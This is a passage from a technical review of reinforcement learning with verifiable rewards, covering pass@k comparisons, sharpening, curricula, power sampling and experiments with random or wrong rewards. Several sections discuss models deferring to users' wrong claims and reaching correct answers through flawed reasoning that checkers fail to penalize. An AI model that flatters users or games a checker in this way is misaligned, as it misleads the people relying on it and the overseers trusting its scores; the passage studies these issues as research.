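Yue and colleagues' curves do not establish that base models generally outperform trained ones at large k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts, so a long stretch in which one curve lies above the other may reflect luck on a few problems. Yang's test requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some smaller k and reliably behind at some larger one. Of nine public RLVR models tested under common length limits, only one passed, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine came from Yue and colleagues' study. For all four, the trained and base curves visibly crossed between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the crossings lacked statistical support.

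A more recent replication is open to the same doubt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop that would amount to one problem in a set of 30.

The length limit on replies also affects the result. Starting models often write longer or less focused solutions, and evaluators count unfinished solutions as wrong. Yang tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, on the same 1,000 problems under three limits. The starting and trained models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with statistical support at 32,000. The shortest limit cut off 31% of the starting model's solutions and 12% of the trained model's.

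Some trained models still fall behind their starting model under better testing when both get many attempts at each problem. With a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Yang also ran GRPO four times from one small base model and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead of it throughout.

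*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the reverse pattern on one group of tool-use tasks, where the trained model was slightly behind the base model at one attempt but ahead by 81% to 77% at 64. Training therefore doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, though some runs do reduce it, usually slightly.

### Why pass@k can fall

Wu and colleagues prove that tilting on a 0/1 reward never lowers the chance of a correct reply to any problem, so it cannot lower pass@k at any k. Training must therefore have done something besides tilting to cause these losses.

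Sharpening is one candidate, because it can raise accuracy on one problem and lower it on another that started out equally hard, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives one correct reply to a problem with probability 10%. If the other 90% is split among 90 different wrong replies at 1% each, squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the correct reply to 53%. If the other 90% is a single wrong reply, the same operation lowers the correct reply to about 1%.

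Yang found such pairs. Before training, a model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Training improved performance on hard problems on average, and the losses at large k came from the 2–3% of problems on which the model settled on one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. The trained model still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue.

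Spillover between problems could have a similar effect. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as reweighting solution strategies that many problems share. When different problems need different strategies, favouring the one that works most often makes the best strategy for some problems less likely. The paper proves that in this situation every update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

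*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training does little to offset such losses. A problem solved in one of eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on it can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

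They also show that a model can gain new successes even when its average falls. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO provides no learning signal when all eight attempts fail, but their version of training made the failed replies less likely, which shifts probability to other replies even before a correct one appears.

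Some of these successes may not be new abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing in all 256 attempts. If training then raises the success rate to one in ten, the problem looks newly solvable even though the base model could already solve it.

### Answers reached by luck

The main objection to pass@k is that a model can reach the correct final answer without correct reasoning. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 0.64). A model that narrows the answer to 100 candidates would almost always get it in that many guesses. Base models also benefit more from luck because their answers tend to be more varied.

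Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem of lucky guesses. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where code must pass every test, and their results there were similar. In mathematics, they also read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, with one ambiguous case set aside, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks suggest that luck does not account for most of the base models' successes, but the AIME sample is tiny.

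Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They defined CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, except that c counts only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct. In one of their AIME examples, the base model wrongly assumes that a rhombus is a square but still arrives at the correct answer, 480. This attempt counts as a success under pass@k but not under CoT-Pass@K.

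They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained by the DAPO recipe, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. But there was little difference on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and no improvement on Minerva.

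The result depends on an automatic judge. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check each solution three times, and reported results under three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They also checked some of the difficult cases by hand and found that at least one of the rules classified each case correctly.

Repeated checks help only if the judge's errors are independent. If it wrongly approves flawed reasoning 10% of the time, three independent checks would all approve it only 0.1% of the time, but a model that reads the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistake. Wrong approvals would mostly help the base model at large K, so they cannot explain the gap, but wrong rejections could. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as faults, so a short but sound solution from the base model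 might fail where a long one from the trained model passes. A convincing test would need human readers to grade solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

Even if the judge is reliable, much of the improvement is compatible with reweighting. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO tends to make correct reasoning more frequent whenever correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. This is the covariance rule with sound reasoning as the trait. In their training run, AIME scores rose within the first 20 steps, or about 320 parameter updates, which looks more like drawing out an existing ability than building a new one. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from faulty reasoning, which the checker had never penalized.

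### What pass@k can show about a disposition

For mathematics and programming, the second premise is roughly right about which problems a model can solve. RLVR mostly raises the success rate on problems the base model can already solve in some of its attempts. The trained model also solves a few problems the base model couldn't, but it sometimes loses the ability to solve a larger number. The evidence about individual replies is less complete, because pass@k doesn't detect a new method for solving a problem that the base model could already solve.

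Deference is different because what matters is how often it occurs. Suppose one model defers to a user's wrong claim in 5% of its replies and another in 40%. In 256 replies, each model would almost certainly defer at least once and resist at least once. Pass@256 would therefore be close to 100% for both behaviours in both models, and would not show the difference that matters to users.

Pass@k tests whether a model can produce a behaviour at all, not how often it does, so it provides no direct evidence that deference survives training.

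## Training that reaches beyond the base model

On standard maths and programming benchmarks, a model trained with RLVR rarely solves a problem that its starting model cannot solve even with many attempts. Most of the evidence that RLVR can do more comes from unusually long training runs and from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand.

### Longer training

The best-known case for expansion is NVIDIA's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its recipe as long training with a KL penalty and periodic resets. *ProRL* reports that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not, with the largest gains where the starting model had been weakest.

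A reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the penalty starts again from zero. In the idealized tilting formula, each reset lets training multiply the odds of a correct reply by the same factor again. If that factor is 9, five rounds multiply the odds by about 59,000, which raises a success rate of one in 100,000 to about 37%. The model would still have to sample a correct reply first, or learn from easier problems that share steps with the hard one.

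The version of ProRL that Wu and colleagues later tested lost more questions than it gained, although it kept its lead on some tasks. To reconcile such mixed findings, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training favours what already works and can narrow a model's range, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. But longer training lowered pass@256 in the experiments of both Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, so length alone is not enough to widen a model's range.

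### Supplying a first success

A problem that the model always fails gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its true success rate is probably below 1.2%. Even at 1.2%, a group of eight replies has only about a 9% chance of containing a success.

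Their curriculum gets around this by adding outside solutions. The researchers first sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They then pick 20 to 43 problems on either side of the 256-attempt limit. The model solves some of these only after dozens of attempts and never solves the others within the limit. A teacher model writes a worked solution to each, including a check halfway through and a look at an alternative method, and the researchers train the original model on these solutions with SFT. Finally, they use GRPO to train it on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt in most groups fails. They run the whole cycle three times.

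Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two AIME exams and MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Average pass@256 was 49.0% before training, 48.5% after ordinary RLVR and 58.8% after the curriculum. The two methods differed most for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH-500, where ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% and the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. But on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B reached 36.7% with ordinary RLVR and only 33.3% with the curriculum.

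These results show that a training pipeline containing RLVR can extend a model's range, but not that RLVR was responsible, because the new solutions came from the teacher. Cai and colleagues did not test the SFT and reinforcement learning steps separately, and distillation is known to add solutions that a model would rarely find on its own.

### Building new skills from old ones

Experiments without a teacher provide a cleaner test. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then g(f(abc)) is ccbbaa. A model that knows both functions should be able to work this out, but it may never have combined them. Reinforcement learning taught the model to handle combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in training.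 This skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

Yuan and colleagues started from a model pretrained on ordinary text, which may already have contained many examples of combining operations. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ruled this out by pretraining a small model from scratch on an invented rewriting system. Each of 20 letters expands into one or more strings, and each string contracts back into its letter. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", a model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these, one after another. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter. The reward depended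 only on the format and the final letter.

The harder problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the limit of 256 tokens, so the model could solve them only by merging steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about one in 11,000. After GRPO, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts, although neither level had appeared in training.

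Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify every step. Early successes consisted mostly of single steps. Merged steps began to spread around iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The checker would have accepted an invalid shortcut that happened to end on the right letter. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful replies, it picked up many such shortcuts, because this method copies everything in a successful reply. GRPO kept them rare, because it also learns from failed replies and makes steps that are more common in them less likely.

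Whether this counts as reweighting depends on whether one measures whole replies or individual steps. Suppose a solution needs three merged steps, and the model makes each of them 1% of the time. The complete solution then appears once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each merged step to 50%, the complete solution appears in one attempt out of eight. Training has only made rare steps common, but the model now produces a complete solution that it practically never produced before.

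The effect also appeared in a full-sized language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, using SFT examples that removed one gate at a time. The model solved 39 of 40 circuits within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per circuit. It also used a simplification that no stage of training had demonstrated or required, and applied it correctly to 7 of 9 circuits.

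### When new behaviour appears

Pretraining largely determined whether merged steps emerged in the rewriting experiments. They emerged when the pretraining data contained runs of contractions. When the data contained the same number of contractions overall but fewer such runs, the model rarely learned to merge them, even though it knew the individual rules.

The difficulty of the training problems matters too. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then trained them with GRPO on problems of various lengths, and counted a reply as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. On problems of 2 to 10 operations, this training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, training on problems of 11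 to 14 operations, just past what the model had mastered, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. This helps explain why studies disagree, since familiar maths benchmarks leave little room for new successes and artificial tasks can leave a lot.

The same researchers varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning transferred the model's skills to that setting when it made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

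Direct reinforcement learning fails if the combined task is too hard for the model. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that on chains of five string operations, the model never sampled a correct answer and so received no reward, even with twice as many attempts. A short round of SFT on combined examples, some of them imperfect, was enough to make reinforcement learning work. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning after SFT improved accuracy on chains of various lengths.

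Other controlled studies found no new strategies. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model two kinds of problem. In one, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In the other, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. SFT taught the model to reason forwards, backwards, or either way at random. Reinforcement learning then used longer problems. Models that knew only one method did not invent the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% if they knew the forward method and about 50% if they knew the backward one. Models that knew both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem.

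*OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests, gave a similar result. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on individual skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy. Training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not help with problems that combined the two.

The positive and negative results are compatible. In the successful experiments, the new behaviour combined or compressed steps the model could already perform, and training included problems the model could sometimes solve. No experiment described above shows RLVR producing a method whose steps the model could not already perform.

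### Getting similar gains without training

If RLVR only sharpened the base model, a better way of sampling should produce the same gains without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole replies in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. Doing this exactly would require the probability of every possible reply, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that only needs to compare two replies at a time.

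1. The base model writes the first 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm compares the old and new versions and decides at random which to keep, favouring the one that is more probable under the base model.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats, until the reply ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

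If the model rewrites by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping the new version is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, cubed and capped at 1. The power is three, not four, because ordinary sampling already supplies one factor of the probability. A new version half as probable as the old one is kept one time in eight. Karan and Du rewrote at low temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately, and adjusted the chance of keeping the new version to account for this. The algorithm never uses a checker or a correct answer.

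They compared the results with those of models trained by GRPO on maths problems. The table also includes HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
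| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and did better on programming. It also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k did not fall behind at large k. Low temperature alone produced 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH-500, so much of the gap between the base model and GRPO came from the randomness of ordinary sampling. The Phi-3.5-mini comparison is weaker evidence of what RLVR can do, because GRPO barely improved that model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

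Power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model is uncertain, and reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with the same Qwen model.

Mittal and colleagues also tested sharpening without training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 65.8% with power sampling and 69.2% with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies as it writes, compared with 66.9% after training on correctness. The results were different on harder problems from AIME and another competition. On these, a 4-billion-parameter model did worse with both methods than with ordinary sampling, while training on correctness raised its accuracy at one attempt and at many. However, that model was already a trained assistant, so its earlier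 training may have already produced the gains available from sharpening.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME, and more of its replies ended in repetition or without an answer. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of GRPO's gain across three pairs of models. Karan and Du's figures imply a larger share, about 61% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even when the gains are measured from low-temperature sampling. The models and training runs differed, so the share of the gain that sharpening can explain is not fixed.

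To find out what GRPO had changed, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side. They let the base model write the reply but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most probable next token. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The base model's confidence helped show where training had changed its choices most, but choosing the right token at those points remained hard.

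With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. The trained model's own pass@256 therefore understates how useful its decisions were. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that new reasoning paths exist, since the combination is a third system and 256 attempts cannot reveal everything a base model might write.

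### Matching the budgets

Many published comparisons give the trained model more attempts than the base model. Tu and colleagues argue that both should get the same number of attempts, with the same prompts and length limits, and that researchers should publish the whole curve of accuracy against number of attempts. When they retested public models on AIME 2024 under standard conditions, one model's score differed from its published score by 7.9 points and another's by 6.1. Some of these differences arose because the original reports averaged scores differently.

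The demand applies to both sides of the debate. Power sampling takes as long to write one reply as a GRPO-trained model would take to write almost nine, even though it looks like a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues' combined system runs two models for every token.

Matching the number of attempts is not enough either. In the curriculum study, Qwen3-8B initially solved 12% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues measured 68% for the base version of that model with the same number of attempts, on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. A difference this large suggests that something in the curriculum study's test conditions, perhaps a short length limit, kept many good solutions from counting. If so, some of the reported expansion may be the model learning to finish its answers.

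The AI proofs of 2026 raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs show what heavily trained systems can do, but not which part of the training made it possible. A proof that is new to mathematics can still have had a small probability under the base model. Such systems also rely on search. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require giving a base model the same tools and the same amount of compute.

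### New answers, new strategies and new dispositions

The statement that RLVR "only reweights" can refer to a model's answers, its strategies or its dispositions.

The reweighting claim, applied to answers, means that the trained model solves only problems that the starting model could already solve in a feasible number of attempts. Pass@k tests this directly. The claim is nearly true for standard maths and programming benchmarks, but false for the rewriting and circuit tasks.

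A model can gain a new strategy, or way of reaching an answer, without solving more problems, and the reverse is also possible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models, for example, solved more problems by learning to carry out a familiar method over more steps. Testing for new strategies requires reading or classifying the steps in a model's solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this and found merged steps that were new procedures made of familiar parts.

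A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as declining to answer when unsure or agreeing with the user. Training can make a disposition much more or less common without changing which problems a model can solve. For example, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, left 81. Both models were able to either answer or decline. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples caused a similar drop in two smaller families of models, so the change is not specific to reinforcement learning.

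The second premise of the argument about deference, that RLVR adds no new replies, concerns answers and strategies. Whether it is true doesn't determine whether deference survives. A model might learn a new strategy, such as merging steps, and still agree with mistaken users as often as before. Deference could also decline without any new replies, since reweighting can make an old habit rare.

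## Why random and wrong rewards can improve a model

If RLVR mostly changes how often a model uses habits it already has, the model may improve even when the reward doesn't identify good replies. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by replacing the correct answers in maths training with progressively worse substitutes, ending with rewards assigned at random. One family of models improved almost as much as it did with correct answers, and researchers still disagree about why.

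### From correct answers to a coin toss

Every run used GRPO with 16 replies per problem and no KL penalty. Each reply scored 1 or 0, and the runs differed only in the rule for giving a 1. The table shows the gain in MATH-500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Its accuracy before these runs was 49.4%.

| Reward | A reply scores 1 if | Gain in points |
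|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the majority vote was wrong, and used that vote as the label. The rewarded answer was therefore one the model was already likely to give. They suggest two reasons why rewarding it might help. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward often goes to mostly sound reasoning. And a reply can match a label only if it reaches a readable final answer, so the reward also encourages good formatting.

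Rewarding correct answers had a larger advantage on newer problems. On AIME 2024, it added 15.3 points to accuracy, while the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, it clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The effect also depended on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse, although rewarding correct answers still helped OLMo 2.

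### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code that it had no way to run. Before training, 65.0% of its replies to MATH-500 contained Python. It wrote a program and then what the program would print. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13.

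Replies with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and replies without it about 28%. (One table in the paper gives 35% for replies without code, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) The format, majority-vote and incorrect rewards raised code use to around 90% within 15 training steps. The random reward raised it more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Rewarding correct answers also raised code use at first, but it fell as the model got better at solving problems without code.

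If the share of answers using code rose from 65.0% to 95.6%, and accuracy with code and with plain language stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise by about 10 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards. A comparison of individual problems gives a similar share. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the model's net gain came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code.

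Shao and colleagues also prompted the habit of writing code directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers gave no reward to replies containing code, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still improved its accuracy on MATH-500. Such training can therefore bring out useful habits other than writing code, such as avoiding repetition.

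The same reward can strengthen a habit in one model and weaken it in another. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its replies, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without. Training on incorrect labels made it write less code but made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more. If training had only strengthened each model's more common habit, both would have written more code, so the incorrect labels must have carried some information about which method worked.

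A coin toss carries no such information, which makes its effect harder to explain.

### How a coin toss can push a model

Under random rewards, each reply is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so the average push on every token is zero. Tilting the model toward replies rewarded by a coin toss also changes nothing on average, because every reply has the same expected factor. Even when most rewarded replies are correct, that alone doesn't explain why random rewards work, because most penalized replies are correct too.

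Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. The argument has five steps.

1. The model writes a batch of replies, and the computer stores the probability of each token at that moment. Training then makes eight updates using the same batch.
2. At the first update, every token still has its stored probability. Clipping does nothing, and the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. By the later updates, chance has moved some tokens away from their stored probabilities.
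3. Suppose a token's probability is now more than 1.2 times its stored value. Clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8 times the stored value the reverse happens, and the average push is upward.
4. The width of this band depends on the stored probability. For a token at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore never pull that token down, but it can pull it up if it falls below 68%. A token at 2% leaves the band at 2.4% or 1.6%, and clipping can pull it back from either side.
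5. Over many batches, likely tokens therefore tend to gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones.

The result is a form of sharpening. A model that already writes code in most replies writes it more often, and its accuracy rises if code helps. The same process operates in Llama and OLMo 2, but those models have no equally useful habit to strengthen.

The probability of a reward hardly mattered. When replies randomly scored 1 with a probability of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, about 98% of groups contain no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. When no reply ever scored 1, accuracy didn't change.

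Tests without clipping gave a less clear result. Code use and the average probability of the tokens the model wrote both rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it in the main comparison. In some runs, the researchers avoided clipping by making only one update per batch. Accuracy stayed within a narrow range, but these runs also made only an eighth as many updates. In others, the researchers removed clipping from the algorithm, and accuracy varied greatly from run to run, sometimes ending high. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* nevertheless presents clipping as the main explanation. It also warns that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

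### Is the bias large enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping happens too rarely to matter. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They conclude that clipping makes the model more certain of its choices but gives no information about which choices are better.

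The factor of 17 is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks. It compares magnitudes, but the unclipped part points in a random direction each time and averages out to zero. Random changes add up with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias adds up in proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore overtake it after about 17², or 289, updates if it always pointed the same way. The actual bias may be smaller or change direction, so this calculation does not show that clipping explains the gains. The gains without clipping are stronger evidence that something else can also raise accuracy.

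Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning algorithms under random rewards. Two simpler methods left accuracy flat, while GRPO and PPO, an older method that also uses clipping, raised or lowered it considerably. On a small choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted toward the options that were more likely at the start, and the simplest method did not. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased toward behavior that is already likely, though the changes in accuracy in both directions suggest that chance matters too.

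Chen and colleagues propose that the result depends on how strong the model is before training. Suppose c of 16 replies are correct. With a correct checker, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct replies add up to c(16 − c)/16. If a coin toss decides each reward, they add up to zero on average, so the expected loss in advantage is 4 when 8 replies are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. On this account, stronger models suffer less from random rewards and are more likely to improve.

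Their experiments fit this pattern. A version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before the run became unstable. It also improved with clipping. When the training problems came from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving, but the distilled Llama and a stronger 32-billion-parameter model improved early in training. *Mirage or Method?* similarly reports that such odd results depend on whether the pretrained model already has a high pass@k on the task.

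The formula explains why random rewards might do little harm, but not why they help. A strong model loses less because training with a correct checker would have improved it less. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 correct replies as for 14. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model's loss comes more from correct replies going unrewarded than from wrong replies being rewarded by chance, but this doesn't explain why accuracy rises either.

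### Memorized problems and unfamiliar prompts

Another possibility is that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered only 2% correctly from the partial text.

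The researchers then generated arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have memorized them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Rewards based on the correct answer, with partial credit for near misses, produced steady improvement. The model eventually did better than its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave unstable results and at most small gains. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance.

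This test removed memorization, but it also replaced varied competition problems with bare calculations. Habits that help with competition problems may not help with calculations, so the result cannot show that memorization alone was responsible. The contamination and clipping accounts are also compatible. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens memorized solutions because the model already gives their tokens a high probability.

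Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the network. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo 2 assigned lower probability to both. Copying internal signals from the trained Qwen model into its base version restored many correct answers, and adjusting particular neurons in the middle layers strengthened or weakened the effect. However, the researchers treated questions that changed from wrong to right as memorized, so some of the answers they counted as remembered could instead reflect an ability that training brought out.

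Contamination is not enough to produce the effect. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve like the distilled Llama, although it too may have been trained on the test. The comparison does not show that the effect can occur without contamination, because the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

Part of the gain may come from the prompt. Chat systems wrap a question in a template, with markers that show who is speaking and often some instructions. A base model may have been trained on little text in this format. Wu and colleagues found that the official template greatly lowered the accuracy of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent gain from RLVR only restored the score Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the team behind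 the original experiments, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as the coin-toss rewards did.

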